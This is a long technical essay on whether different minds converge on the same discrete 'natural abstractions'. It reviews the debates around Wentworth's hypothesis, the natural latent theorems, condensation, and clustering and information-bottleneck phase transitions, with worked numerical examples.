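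Wentworth disagreed, arguing that an agent without extremely precise measurements can rely only on large-scale quantities, here pressure, volume and temperature, as with Soares's numbered particle. He allowed one exception, an agent that cared only about, say, the tenth most significant bit of the position. It could not predict that bit at all, so it would need no abstractions.

Soto objected that pressure carries no information about where a particular particle is, because all the particles are in the same situation. Soto and Wentworth can both be right, since a summary may contain everything relevant along with much that is irrelevant. In a still, settled gas, the particle is about equally likely to be anywhere in the box, whatever the pressure. The agent therefore needs only the part of Wentworth's summary that describes the box and has no reason to learn the rest.

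Wentworth then said that an agent's senses determine which states of the gas it can tell apart, and that the agent can choose only what further information to throw away. Soto concluded that an observer with different senses might need different summaries, and that natural abstractions therefore depend on the observer and possibly on its goals. Wentworth agreed, which is a significant concession because the gas is the best example of a system that every mind should summarize in the same way.

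Wentworth expected the set of abstractions to depend less on the observer as agents become more capable. In a game where players learn how to win only late on, they do well to first gather resources and information and build general-purpose tools. An agent with goals of this kind benefits from learning many abstractions and picking up new ones when it needs them. People, for example, cannot see infrared light but can build a thermal camera. Wentworth thought that if an AI system came to care about some obscure molecular pattern, he could probably understand the concept once he paid attention to it. Soto found this reasonable but wanted quantitative arguments, since the hypothesis is of little use if observers converge only slightly.

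### Senses, limits and goals

Alfred Harwood (2024), in *Abstractions are not Natural*, argues that minds share abstractions almost entirely because the minds are similar. He removes the similarities one at a time. A system with a colour camera can form the concept of blue, but an otherwise identical system with a black-and-white camera cannot. Someone who has never come across a laptop has no concept of one. A tarantula could attend lectures on Bulgarian history without forming a concept of Bulgaria. Harwood expects defenders to respond to each case by requiring similar senses, surroundings or limits. With enough such conditions, the hypothesis would claim only that identical minds form identical concepts.

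To isolate the effect of goals, he imagines a game on a six-by-six grid of black and white cells. An agent sees the whole grid, moves a cursor one cell at a time, and can flip the colour of the cell under it. With plenty of memory, the agent can store a separate instruction for every cell, but if its program has to be short, it does better to group the cells. An agent that scores points for a black top half and a white bottom half should learn those two concepts. An otherwise identical agent that scores points for a white rim and a black centre should learn "rim" and "centre".

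There are about 34 billion ways to divide 36 cells into two groups, and each is useful for some goal. A set containing all of these divisions would fit every agent but exclude nothing. But the cells in this game start with random colours, so you can't infer one cell's colour from another's, and there is no redundant information for a natural abstraction to summarise. Wentworth's theory therefore gives no reason to expect convergence here. A fairer test would start every cell in the top half with the same colour and hide most of the grid. An agent could then infer the colours of the hidden cells in that half from a visible one, so it would have a reason to learn "top half" even if it scored points only for the rim.

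Wentworth replied that agents need broadly the same environment, but not the same senses. Infrared and radio, for example, became useful concepts for people as their capabilities grew. Another commenter cited Tadoma, a method by which deafblind people follow speech by touch, as evidence that very different senses can lead to the same concepts. Wentworth said that agents also don't need similar limits or goals, as long as these reward general-purpose capabilities and the agents acquire them. He called a lack of convergence across different limits and goals one of the standard things that would falsify the hypothesis. Weaker agents may use only some of the natural abstractions, but he does not expect even them to use a continuum of abstractions.

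He also explained that capable agents would converge on natural abstractions because they need them to reason both efficiently and correctly. An agent that avoids them must either simulate every particle, which takes exponentially more computation, or use a summary that does not match the world, which makes its predictions wrong.

Honeybees are a harder case for this reply. People can learn what a bee's dance means, but working it out took years of study by people who specifically wanted to understand bees. Harwood objects that this is very different from minds converging by default. His objection doesn't settle whether a capable mind could learn the concept, but it matters for alignment because an AI system might never make a comparable effort to learn human concepts.

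### Concepts at the human scale

Margot Stakenborg, who has a background in theoretical physics and the philosophy of physics, questions whether even a gas has observer-independent abstractions. In *An Ontology of Representations*, she points out that physicists calculate entropy by dividing the possible states of the particles into cells and counting those that fit a given large-scale description. Physics does not determine the division, so observers could divide the states differently and obtain different large-scale variables.

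This affects entropy more than it affects Wentworth's example. Halving the size of every cell doubles each count, which adds the same constant to every entropy and leaves the differences between states unchanged. The energy, volume and number of particles do not depend on the cells. But someone still has to choose which large-scale quantities to describe, and Wentworth had already conceded to Soto that the choice depends partly on the observer's senses.

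Stakenborg also doubts that concepts from different scales fit into one scheme. Ray optics treats light as straight lines and works well when the wavelength is very small. Where many rays meet, as in the bright curve at the bottom of a cup, it predicts infinite brightness. Wave optics avoids this, but physicists need special approximations to derive the pattern from it, and they describe the result with concepts from both theories. If physics is a patchwork of this kind, data from more scales may never yield a single ontology. That would be evidence against one global set of concepts, but not against gaps between concepts. Stakenborg argues that the concepts change abruptly from one theory to another, which fits a discrete set better than a continuum.

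She accepts that today's AI systems learn similar concepts, but attributes this to their training. People made the text and photographs these systems learn from, chose subjects that interested them, and used instruments designed around human senses and theories. A system that learned only from quantum simulations or protein folding might form quite different concepts. If so, an AI system's grasp of human concepts would depend on training methods that could change.

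A defender can answer that each source of data reveals a different part of the same fixed set. Systems that all learn from human data cannot settle this. One commenter on the essay, who had trained similar networks on text and on gene expression, thought both sides were partly wrong. The commenter reported that scrambling the order of the data destroyed 95% of the signal, and took this as evidence that structure in the world constrains what networks learn. The report is informal and does not address whether the resulting concepts are discrete.

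### Whether any observation could refute the reply

The reply that observers select from one fixed set would fit almost any case, not just these. If we list every concept used by any mind in a group and call the list the set of natural abstractions, each mind uses a subset of it by definition. Harwood noticed this problem in the discussion of his post. When he pointed to systems that did not share abstractions, people readily agreed but did not count it as evidence against the hypothesis.

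Wentworth's reply to him makes two predictions that rule some things out, but both need to be more precise. First, Wentworth expects generally capable agents in the same environment to be able to use nearly all the same abstractions. But he also holds that full capability requires this, so a defender could dismiss any agent that failed as not capable enough. To avoid this circular reasoning, researchers would have to measure capability separately, for example by performance on tasks chosen in advance. The second prediction, that no agent uses a continuum, avoids this problem, but testing it requires the missing measure of closeness between concepts.

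Researchers could also test whether the set is small by listing the abstractions that different minds use and checking whether the list levels off as they add more minds. Suppose there are 1,000 natural abstractions and each mind uses 200 of them at random. Five minds would use about 670 different abstractions between them, ten about 890, and twenty about 990. If each mind invented its own 200, twenty minds would use 4,000. Real minds do not choose at random, but the list should still level off if the set is small and fixed. The minds would need to have learned from very different data, since shared human data could have the same effect. Researchers would also need to decide in advance what counts as the same concept, because a loose enough standard would make any list level off.

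A more direct test needs a theory that rules out some concepts before anyone checks which ones minds use. *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations* (2025) asks why a water bottle seems like a natural thing to think about but its left half does not. If a theory could derive that difference from the structure of the world, a capable agent that relied on left halves of bottles would be evidence against the theory. The theorems on natural latents are an attempt at such a theory, but their results depend on which variables one starts with.

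## What the theorems on natural latents establish

Two models can make exactly the same predictions but work differently inside, a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Minds that agree about what will happen may therefore have different concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) compare two such minds, Alice and Bob, and look for a condition on Alice's concepts that ensures Bob's model contains the same information, however his model works.

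### Mediation and redundancy

Alice and Bob observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, such as two well-separated chunks of a gas. They agree on the probability of every possible observation. Each explains the observations with a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly. Alice's latent variable may be quite different from Bob's.

A latent variable Λ mediates between the parts if they are statistically independent once you know its value:

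P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

For example, the early rolls of a die of unknown bias help you predict the later ones only because you can estimate the bias from them. If you already know the bias, they don't help. A mediator has to contain everything the parts have in common, but it may also contain much more. Even a complete record of X₁ is a mediator, because once you have it, you learn nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁ again.

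A latent variable is redundant if you can work out its value from each part alone. For example, the colour of a bicycle is redundant over small patches of its picture, since any patch shows it. A redundant latent contains only information that the parts have in common, but not necessarily all of it.

A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant, so it contains everything the parts share and nothing else. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. You can measure it in any chunk of the gas, and once you know it, knowing the particles in one chunk doesn't help you predict the particles in another.

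Real cases rarely meet these conditions exactly, so the theory measures the shortfall in bits. The mediation error is the information that the parts still give about each other once you know the latent. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about the latent that remains after you see only one part. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of uncertainty, and 0 bits means that the part fully determines the latent. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, from 2024, had already used this measure of redundancy error.

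### Any mediator determines any redundant latent

The central theorem is that if Λ and Λ′ are latent variables over the same parts, with Λ a mediator and Λ′ redundant, then anyone who knows Λ can work out Λ′. Suppose you knew Λ but were still unsure of Λ′. You could read off Λ′ from X₁, and you would then have learned something about X₂, because X₂ contains Λ′ too. But Λ is a mediator, so once you know Λ, X₁ should give you no further information about X₂.

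Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem with diagrams of statistical dependence, while *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* proves it by algebra. For two parts, the version with errors is

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂)

where H(Λ′ | Λ) is the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains once you know Λ. The bound follows from asking what would happen if you also looked at X₁. Any uncertainty left after that is at most H(Λ′ | X₁). The uncertainty that X₁ removes is at most what it reveals about X₂, which is the mediation error, plus H(Λ′ | X₂) to allow for X₂ not quite settling Λ′. If each redundancy error is at most ε_red, the total is at most ε_med + 2ε_red.

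Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it in two batches of 1,000 and computes the median of each, which only records whether heads or tails came up more often. The bias is an exact mediator between the two batches. The median is nearly redundant, because both batches almost always have the same one unless the coin is close to fair. Someone who has seen only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the median of the first. This figure is plausible, since 1,000 flips leave much doubt only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. That happens about 6% of the time, and the doubt is then roughly 1 bit.

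The theorem therefore guarantees that the bias determines the median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. This bound can be halved to 0.058 bits because the median is computed from the first batch and so has no redundancy error there. A direct calculation gives about 0.041 bits, fairly close to the halved bound.

The median is not a natural latent because it contains at most one of the roughly 3.9 bits of information that the two batches share.

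### One natural latent for each choice of parts

Because a natural latent is both a mediator and redundant, the theorem implies that every other mediator determines it and that it determines every other redundant latent. It is therefore the smallest mediator and the largest redundant latent. Two natural latents over the same parts must determine each other, so they can differ only in how they label the same information, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

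This is the closest any of these theorems comes to the claim that natural concepts are discrete. Once you fix the parts and allow no error, no second natural latent keeps slightly different information. The theorem also provides a measure of how close two concepts are, which Wentworth's early remarks lacked. The measure is the number of bits of uncertainty that each concept leaves about the other.

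The result is weaker when errors are allowed. If two candidates each have errors of at most 0.01 bits, knowing either one leaves at most 0.03 bits of uncertainty about the other. But as the allowed error grows, candidates may differ gradually more, so the theorem does not establish a gap between good candidates and slightly worse ones.

### What Bob's model has to contain

Wentworth and Lorell use these results to answer their question about Alice and Bob. Provided that both latents mediate between X₁ and X₂, Alice can be certain that hers is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is natural. She needs redundancy because Bob's latent might be a complete record of X₁ or of X₂, so she has to be able to work out hers from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone.

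If an old theory predicted two parts of the world correctly, and a new theory explains everything that connects them, then any natural latent of the old theory is a function of the new theory's latents. One suggested use of this result is for scientists to check whether a concept will survive a change of theory, as Newtonian gravity survives within general relativity.

But the guarantee covers only information that Bob has, which he may never have used. If he records the position and velocity of every particle in one chunk of gas, he has enough to calculate the temperature, but he may never have done so and may have no concept of temperature. Wentworth and Lorell offer only informal reasons to expect that he would form the concept. They argue that a mind with limited room for information should tend towards the smallest mediator, and that a mind that cannot rely on any single input should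 tend to track redundant information.

Calculating one latent from another may also be impractical. Jenner and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that information theory ignores how hard information is to extract. Some scrambling functions are easy to apply but practically impossible to reverse. A concept and its scrambled version contain the same information, yet someone with only the scrambled version could not use the concept. Wentworth agreed entirely and said he was working on the problem. The 2025 theorems still don't account for this difficulty, so the paper's guarantee of translation holds only "in principle".

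### Speed, temperature and their mixtures

Jenner and colleagues showed that redundancy alone does not favour a gear's speed and temperature over mixtures of the two. Natural latents only partly solve this problem, as a small calculation shows. Suppose speed and temperature are independent, and each is equally likely to be 1, 2, 4 or 8 in suitable units. Suppose also that every chunk of the gear reveals both, and that the chunks have nothing else in common.

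The natural latent over the chunks is then the pair (speed, temperature), which holds 4 bits. Speed multiplied by temperature is redundant, since you can compute it from any chunk, but it holds only 2.66 bits. It leaves out the other 1.34 bits that the chunks share, so it fails the mediation requirement and is not a natural latent.

It does not rule out the pair (speed, product). Anyone who has this pair can divide to get the temperature, so it holds the same 4 bits and is an equally good form of the natural latent. In this example, even a single mixed number can hold everything. If you raise the temperature to the power 1.1 and multiply by the speed, the sixteen combinations give sixteen different results, so you can recover both quantities from the result. The same is true of the power 1.11 and of almost any other. The theorem copes with this continuum of mixtures by treating them all as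 one latent, and gives no reason to prefer speed and temperature. (With a real gear, measurement errors would make it hard to recover two quantities from one number.)

Requiring the separate concepts to be independent of each other rules out the pair of speed and the product, but still leaves far too many options. Any arrangement of the sixteen combinations on a four-by-four grid gives two independent quantities with four equally likely values each, one given by the row and the other by the column. If we ignore the labels, there are about 18 billion such pairs, and speed and temperature are one of them.

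*Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, an explanation of Wentworth and Lorell's work, calls this the problem of factorisation, or how a mind separates the concepts it stores together. For example, an orange could be grouped with balls or with fruit. Some ways of dividing concepts may compress the world so much better than others that all minds end up with them, or each mind may improvise. According to the post, little is known about this.

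The gear's surroundings can help separate speed from temperature. Suppose a second gear of the same size meshes with it and has its own, unrelated temperature. The two gears turn at the same rate, so a chunk of one and a chunk of the other share only the speed. The natural latent between them is therefore the speed alone, which holds 2 bits. The product and other mixtures of speed and temperature no longer qualify, because you cannot work out the first gear's temperature from the second gear. A metal housing that doesn't turn but is as hot as the first gear would single out temperature in the same way.

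Similarly, two pistons of gas that push against each other reach the same pressure but can stay at different temperatures, so pressure alone is the natural latent between them. If the pistons exchange heat but do not push on each other, the natural latent is temperature.

This argument supports separate concepts better than the uniqueness theorem does. It suggests that speed is a separate concept because many things share a speed but not a temperature. However, no theorem yet shows how many quantities would be separate in this way in a rich environment, or whether there would be gaps between them.

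### Latents that share information

Natural latents over different parts can overlap by sharing information. Take three independent fair coin flips, A, B and C. Let X₁ and X₂ both record A and B, and let X₃ and X₄ both record B and C. The natural latent over X₁ and X₂ is the pair (A, B), and the one over X₃ and X₄ is (B, C). Both contain B, but neither determines the other, since someone who knows A and B still has to guess C.

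For example, if X₁ and X₂ are two fir trees and X₃ and X₄ are two acacias, then A is what firs share with each other but not with acacias, C is what acacias share with each other but not with firs, and B is what all these trees share. General knowledge of firs and general knowledge of acacias overlap in knowledge of trees. B by itself is also a natural latent over one fir and one acacia.

All the conditions hold exactly here, so the overlap does not come from approximation. The theorems do not support the claim that natural concepts are "non-overlapping" in the sense of sharing no information. No series of intermediate latents leads from (A, B) to (B, C), so the example does not involve blending.

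The four trees together have no natural latent. B is the only information you could read off each tree. Someone who knows only B can still learn about one fir from the other, because both record A, so B does not mediate.

### When no natural latent exists

Wentworth and Lorell give the exact condition for two parts, X₁ and X₂, to have a natural latent. Some feature of X₁ must always equal some feature of X₂, and the parts must be independent once you know that feature. Parts that are only loosely related don't meet this condition.

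Two bits that match 90% of the time have no exact natural latent, because no informative feature of one always equals a feature of the other. They have no good approximate natural latent either. With no latent at all, the mediation error is the 0.53 bits of information that they share, as in the Telephone example. If one of the bits is the latent, it mediates perfectly, but knowing only the other bit leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. Both errors are about half the information a single bit can hold.

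Whether a system has a natural latent also depends on how finely you divide it. Three single flips of a coin with unknown bias have no natural latent, because each flip determines only its own outcome, and the outcomes can differ. A thousand flips divided into two batches of 500 come closer to having one, because you can estimate the bias well from either batch. Wentworth and Lorell also recommend this kind of grouping because their error bounds get worse as the number of parts grows.

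Many everyday things are hard to fit into this scheme. You cannot tell from a single atom whether it belongs to a dog or an elephant, so "dog" is not redundant over atoms. Wentworth conceded that it would be too strict to require that every atom be enough to identify the animal. Requiring only that the dog still be recognisable with one atom missing would be too lenient, since you could remove far more and still recognise it. He considered an intermediate condition, that most random samples of 2% of the atoms should be enough to identify the animal. The obvious version of this condition fails because one can construct artificial codes in which every 2% sample is enough to determine the answer but single atoms give no information about it.

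### The choice of parts

A more basic limit is that the theorems take the division into parts as given. Alice and Bob have to agree on what X₁ and X₂ are before any of the results apply.

Jenner and colleagues illustrated the problem with two particles on a line that are always on the same side of the origin. If their positions are otherwise random, the side is a natural latent, because you can read it off either particle. But you can also describe the particles by their centre of mass and their separation. You can tell the side from the centre of mass but not from the separation, so the side is no longer redundant. Both descriptions contain the same information, and physicists use both.

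Wentworth replied that the locality of causes strongly favours one way of dividing the universe into variables. He saw no sense in variables that combine the states of five widely separated patches of space, since a mind's senses would not deliver them in that form. Minds may still describe each patch in different ways, but he argued that this makes no difference, and the theorems support him on that point. Replacing X₁ with its cube, for example, does not change how well mediation and redundancy hold.

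His critics remained sceptical. They thought it reasonable to describe many particles by their centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, although each of these variables depends on all the particles. They also doubted that one can separate harmless local changes of variable from harmful ones, since many small changes in overlapping neighbourhoods may add up to variables that mix things from all over the system.

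Locality is a good way to choose the parts of a gas or a piece of metal, because every observer sees one region at a time. But it does not settle how large the chunks should be, and the coin flips show that their size can determine whether a natural latent exists. Locality is also less helpful for human affairs. Someone looking for the natural latent behind a society's idea of ownership could take the parts to be people, court cases or transactions, and each choice might give a different result.

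The choice of parts also affects how many concepts there are. Ten parts have 1,013 subsets with at least two members, and each may have a natural latent. For example, any large enough group of dogs has general properties, including the group of grey dogs with three legs. The theorems do not imply that the total is small or identify which of these latents a mind would learn.

### Noisy latents and exact ones

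The 2025 paper requires a natural latent to be "deterministic", meaning that each part alone determines the latent. Wentworth and Lorell's earlier work used a weaker, "stochastic" condition, which requires only that once you know one part, the other gives you no further information about the latent.

A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gave an example in which the temperature of a room affects whether a mirror fogs up and whether you have goose pimples. If both happen at about the same temperature, then once you have seen the mirror, you learn nothing more about the temperature from your skin, but you still don't know it exactly. The temperature is therefore a stochastic natural latent, but not a deterministic one.

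The difference matters for discreteness because the weaker, stochastic condition allows a continuum of latents. If you add the outcome of an unrelated random event to any natural latent, the result still satisfies that condition, and you can add as much or as little randomness as you like. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, so does a deterministic one that is nearly as good. For the mirror, the deterministic latent would be roughly whether the room is at a temperature that fogs it. *$500 Bounty Problem* (April 2025) offered a reward for a proof. A comment on the post suggested the basic idea of dropping the latent's finer digits, which are mostly noise.

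In August 2025 they announced a proof that a deterministic latent exists whenever a stochastic one does. They then built the paper *Natural Latents* around deterministic latents, believing that this lost no generality. One step of the proof turned out to be invalid and they could not repair it, so the online version of the paper gained a note that the problem was still open. The error did not affect the theorems in the paper, since these assume deterministic latents from the start.

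*Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* gave a new proof on 11 August 2026, so the claim counts as proved again, though readers have had only two months to check the argument. A commenter found that any guarantee has to apply to the sum of the errors. If the deterministic latent must mediate at least as well as the stochastic one, its redundancy errors can be many times larger.

The commenter explains that a stochastic latent can use a coin flip to choose between two ways of summarising the parts, so it can reach any compromise between them. A deterministic latent has to sort the possible states into fixed groups, and a finite system allows only finitely many groupings. According to the commenter, deterministic latents therefore form a discrete "finite set of points", whereas stochastic latents fill a continuous region.

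But the points can lie very close together. In the example of two batches of 1,000 coin flips, the exact bias is a stochastic natural latent with a redundancy error of about half a bit, because a second batch doubles the data and so always improves the estimate somewhat. Flipping the coin more often does not reduce this error. To get a deterministic latent, you have to round the bias, for example into ranges of width 0.1. These could begin at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, or at 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on. Neither choice is clearly better, and someone who knows which of the first ranges the bias is in still has a full bit of uncertainty about which of the second ranges it is in.

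You could also shift the boundaries by as little as a thousandth, the smallest difference one batch can show, which would produce a long series of near-duplicates. Wentworth would presumably call them slightly different records of a single concept, the bias, as he does when algorithms draw the edges of a cluster differently. That view is sensible, but it assumes that the bias is the concept. The theorem about deterministic latents does not pick out one way of rounding the bias.

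### Condensation

Natural latents leave open the question of how to divide information into separate concepts. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, addresses this question. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, from March 2026, describes concepts as small chunks that together make up a complete model of a complicated world, and notes that the choice of chunks often seems arbitrary.

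Abram Demski's review, *Condensation*, contrasts condensation with Claude Shannon's information theory, which studies how to encode information when you have to encode all of it. In condensation, you store information without knowing which questions you will have to answer, and you want to look up as little as possible for each one. Demski writes in *Condensation and relevance* that compression mashes all the information together, while condensation sorts it into "discrete droplets".

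The theory does this by attaching each latent variable to a set of observables, and these sets may overlap. In the example of the four trees, we attach A to the two firs, C to the two acacias and B to all four trees. To answer a question about one fir, we look up A and B, which are exactly the 2 bits the fir contains. To answer a question about a fir and an acacia, we look up A, B and C, which are exactly the 3 bits the two trees contain. If we stored A, B and C as a single unit, we would have to retrieve all 3 bits even for a question about one fir.

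Condensation therefore works for the four trees together, even though no natural latent exists over them. It also handles shared information. A fir and an acacia both depend on B, which is now a separate item stored once.

Eisenstat proves what *Research directions in condensation* calls an objectivity theorem. In the summary given by *Elementary condensation*, any two agents who carve up the data well enough will agree on what the concepts are. If that held without qualification, it would come close to what Wentworth wants.

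The gears example shows why some qualification is necessary. With two meshed gears, the obvious scheme attaches the speed to every chunk and each temperature to the chunks of its own gear. If the four speeds and the four temperatures are each numbered from 0 to 3, we can add the first gear's speed and temperature numbers, divide by 4 and keep the remainder. This remainder is independent of the speed and holds 2 bits, and anyone who knows the speed can recover the temperature from it. A mind could therefore store the remainder instead of the temperature without ever having to look up an extra bit. Both schemes include the speed and capture the same information about the first gear's speed and temperature taken together, but only the first treats temperature as a separate concept. As before, settling the matter would require something else in the world that shares the temperature but not the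 speed.

Condensation also starts from a given list of observables, and its discreteness comes partly from that list. Each latent is attached to a set of observables, and these sets are distinct by definition because an observable is either in a set or not. Four trees give only a few sets, which are clearly different. But if the observables are a million small patches of a landscape, two sets can differ by a single patch, and the latents attached to them may hold almost the same information. Whether they do depends on how sharply the landscape changes from one patch to the next.

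## Whether a continuous world yields separate concepts

In a comment on Wentworth's 2021 post, one reader expected concepts to vary gradually from mind to mind, as the best 100-colour palette varies with the picture and the method used to choose the colours. Wentworth expected minds to settle on one of a few distinct groupings, as different clustering methods do with a scatter of points.

The two examples use different kinds of data. Wentworth's scatter of points has six clumps with empty space between them. The colours in a photograph often shade into one another, and somebody chose in advance to have 100 colours in the palette. Where the shading is smooth, a slightly lighter brown would do nearly as well as the brown in the palette. Both sides could be right about their own example, which leaves open whether most of the world is more like the clumps or the photograph.

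Wentworth's claim does not depend much on the palette. It can hold even if colour varies continuously, as temperature does. The 100 palette entries divide colour's values into categories, and his view does not require every such division to be natural, however people name colours. Categories he does consider natural, such as "tree", are a harder test of his claim.

### Definitions that depend on each other

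In the comments on a later essay by Wentworth and Lorell, a reader objected that defining "dog" as a cluster is circular. To find the general properties of dogs, you have to know which animals are dogs, and to know that, you need the general properties. Wentworth answered that definitions that depend on each other are common in science and usually harmless. If one equation defines y as 10 − x and another defines x as 10 − y, the second repeats the first, so infinitely many pairs of numbers fit. If the second equation defines x as y + 4 instead, only x = 7 and y = 3 fit, although each number is still defined in terms of the other.

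Clustering uses two definitions of this kind. One defines each point's cluster in terms of the clusters' properties, and the other defines those properties in terms of the points in each cluster. Wentworth argued that as long as neither definition merely repeats the other, there may be several solutions, but each will usually be isolated from the rest. The data then allow only a small, discrete set of candidates, and he thinks this is part of what happens with "dog".

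For example, the points 0, 1, 10 and 11 can be split into two groups in seven ways. Only the split {0, 1} and {10, 11}, with means of 0.5 and 10.5, puts every point nearer to its own group's mean than to the other's. The split {0} and {1, 10, 11} has means of 0 and 7.33, so 1 is nearer to the other group's mean. The split {0, 11} and {1, 10} gives both groups a mean of 5.5, so every point is equally near to both means, but moving any point slightly breaks the tie.

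If the point at 1 moves gradually upwards, the mean of the lower group rises smoothly, but the group's membership stays the same until the point reaches 7, when it has to join 10 and 11. Wentworth described this behaviour in his reply about the palette. But between 4.2 and 7 both groupings are consistent, so two minds with the same data could sort the point differently.

A consistent split can be unique even when the data have no gaps, so the argument shows less than it seems to. If you fill in the example with every whole number from 0 to 11, the only split without ties is between 5 and 6. If you then add 12 and 13, the boundary moves to between 6 and 7. If you add the same two points to the original four, the boundary stays in the empty space between 1 and 10. Mutual definition limits the number of solutions for fixed data and a fixed method, but the reader with the palette asked what happens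 when the data and the method change. The boundary stays in place under those changes only if the gaps in the data are wide.

Sometimes the solutions form a continuum rather than a discrete set. For example, points spread evenly over a round disc can be divided into two groups by any line through the centre. The means of the two halves lie directly opposite each other across the line, each at 0.42 of the radius from the centre. Every point is nearer to the mean of its own half than to the other mean, so a cut at any angle is a consistent solution.

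Wentworth claimed isolated solutions only for typical cases, and a perfect disc is not typical. Stretching the disc by 1% leaves only two consistent cuts through its centre, one across the long axis and one along it. The cut along the long axis is unstable, so a small nudge eventually turns it into the other. But the best cut has a squared error only about 1% lower than the worst. Repeatedly reassigning the points and recalculating the means takes about 200 rounds to turn a cut from 45 degrees off the best one to within 1 degree of it. In practice, a mind that stopped early or tolerated 1% more error could still use almost any cut in the continuum.

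Isolated solutions also do not guarantee that minds will agree. *Deterministic Annealing for Clustering, Compression, Classification, Regression, and Related Optimization Problems* (Rose, 1998) describes 25 runs of the standard clustering procedure, each from a different random start, on data from six clumps of different sizes and spreads. The best run reached a squared error of 6.4, but 80% of the runs got stuck at solutions with an error of 12.5. Rose's method reached 5.7 regardless of where it started. A defender of the hypothesis could say that the stuck runs represent weak minds and that more capable minds would find the best grouping. Wentworth made a similar allowance for poor algorithms in his reply about the palette.

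The choice of properties is another source of disagreement. The reader who raised the circularity objection pointed out that we look at fur, barks and genomes because we already know what dogs are like. Wentworth agreed that this is a separate problem, but argued that dogs form a cluster whichever of these properties you use. This argument works for dogs because so many of their properties are correlated. It fails for four points at the corners of a rectangle 4 units wide and 3 units high. The best split into two groups is left and right, but if you measure height in units half as long, the rectangle becomes 6 units high and the best split is top and bottom.

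### How many groups to form

Most of these examples fix the number of groups at two, but a mind has no preset number of concepts. It has to balance accuracy against simplicity, and it can weight the two in any proportion. Two lines of work show that the number of groups can still change in jumps as that proportion changes smoothly.

Rose's method, deterministic annealing, gives every point a probability of belonging to each cluster. It minimises D − TH, where D is the average squared distance from the points to the centres of their clusters, H is the randomness of the assignments, and T is a number that Rose calls the temperature by analogy with physics. When T is high, randomness matters so much that all the centres sit at the same place and there is effectively one cluster. As T falls, a cluster splits in two when

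T = 2λ

where λ is the variance of the cluster along the direction in which it is most spread out. The split follows that direction.

The points 0, 1, 10 and 11 have a variance of 25.25, so they first split into two pairs at a temperature of 50.5. Each pair has a variance of 0.25 and does not split until the temperature falls to 0.5, so two clusters are the best answer while the temperature falls by a factor of about 100. Points spread evenly between 0 and 11 also split in two, at a temperature of about 20, but the halves have to split again by the time the temperature reaches 5, which is a fall by a factor of only 4.

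The number of clusters jumps in both cases, so a jump alone does not show that the world contains separate groups. It is better evidence if the number stays the same over a wide range of trade-offs between accuracy and simplicity. *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning* (2020) describes a related idea from Strouse and Schwab, who choose the number of clusters by looking for a sharp kink in the curve that relates accuracy to simplicity. At such a kink, the same solution is best over a wide range of trade-offs.

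Rose's illustration has six round clumps of equal spread, much like Wentworth's scatter. As the temperature fell, the number of clusters increased from one to six, one at a time. After the temperature fell by about another 43%, there were 19. Rose calls this an "explosion" and explains that a round clump has no preferred direction to split in, which is the same problem as with the disc. The six clumps are therefore discrete, but the method finds no natural subdivisions within them. Wentworth's remark that a language could have seventeen notions of snow, each as unambiguous as the next, would hold only if snow itself came in seventeen clumps.

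Annealing still depends on how we measure distance, as the rectangle does. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, avoided this by asking what a summary is for. A recording of speech contains far more information than a transcript, but how much of it matters depends on whether you want to know the words or who is speaking. They therefore start from a source X and something else, Y, that one wants to predict. The best summary S minimises

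I(X; S) − β I(S; Y)

The first term is the number of bits that S keeps about X, and the second is the number it provides about Y, multiplied by a weight β. If β is 20, it is worth keeping up to 20 bits about X for each extra bit about Y. At β = 0, everything falls into a single group, and raising β can make the summary as detailed as you like.

The parts of the solution again define each other, because an item's probability of belonging to a group depends on how closely the group's prediction about Y matches the item's own, and the group's prediction is an average over its members. *The Dual Information Bottleneck* (2020) reports that as β changes, clusters split and their number changes at certain critical values, while the best summary changes continuously between those values. *The Information Bottleneck's Ordinary Differential Equation* (2023) traces the condition for these splits back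 to Rose's work on clustering.

### How sharp the jumps are

The critical values have a simple formula when X and Y follow bell curves. In this case the summary consists of continuous quantities, so it is closer to the speed and temperature of a gear than to categories such as "tree". Chechik, Globerson and colleagues (2005), in *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables*, showed that the best summary adds one quantity at a time, each a weighted mixture of the variables in X. A quantity enters at

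β = 1 / (1 − λ)

where λ is now the share of its variance that remains once you know Y. If Y accounts for half the variance of one quantity and 5% of another, λ is 0.5 for the first and 0.95 for the second, and the critical values are 2 and 20. The best summary is empty when β is below 2, contains one quantity between 2 and 20, and contains both above 20.

This supports discreteness, because two minds that value accuracy differently will keep the same quantities in the same order, although one may stop earlier than the other. It also helps rule out the mixtures of speed and temperature, because a mind with β between 2 and 20 keeps one quantity by itself. But if Y accounts for equal shares of two quantities, both enter at the same value of β, and the formula gives no reason to prefer them to mixtures of the two.

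But Chechik and colleagues point out that a new quantity enters with a weight of zero, so the summary changes continuously even when the number of quantities in it jumps. They call this a "continuous rank". By their formula, the quantity with a critical value of 20 contributes about 0.04 bits about X when β is 21, and about 1.2 bits when β is 100. Two minds with β at 19.9 and 20.1 would have different numbers of concepts but know almost exactly the same things.

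Summaries that assign every item to exactly one group can change more abruptly. *Intelligence, physics and information* (2020) studies a version of the bottleneck that produces these hard groupings, and finds that the best grouping jumps as the trade-off changes. The jumps occur partly because the rule for choosing a grouping applies a fixed penalty per bit, which can skip over intermediate groupings that would be best for a mind with a fixed amount of memory.

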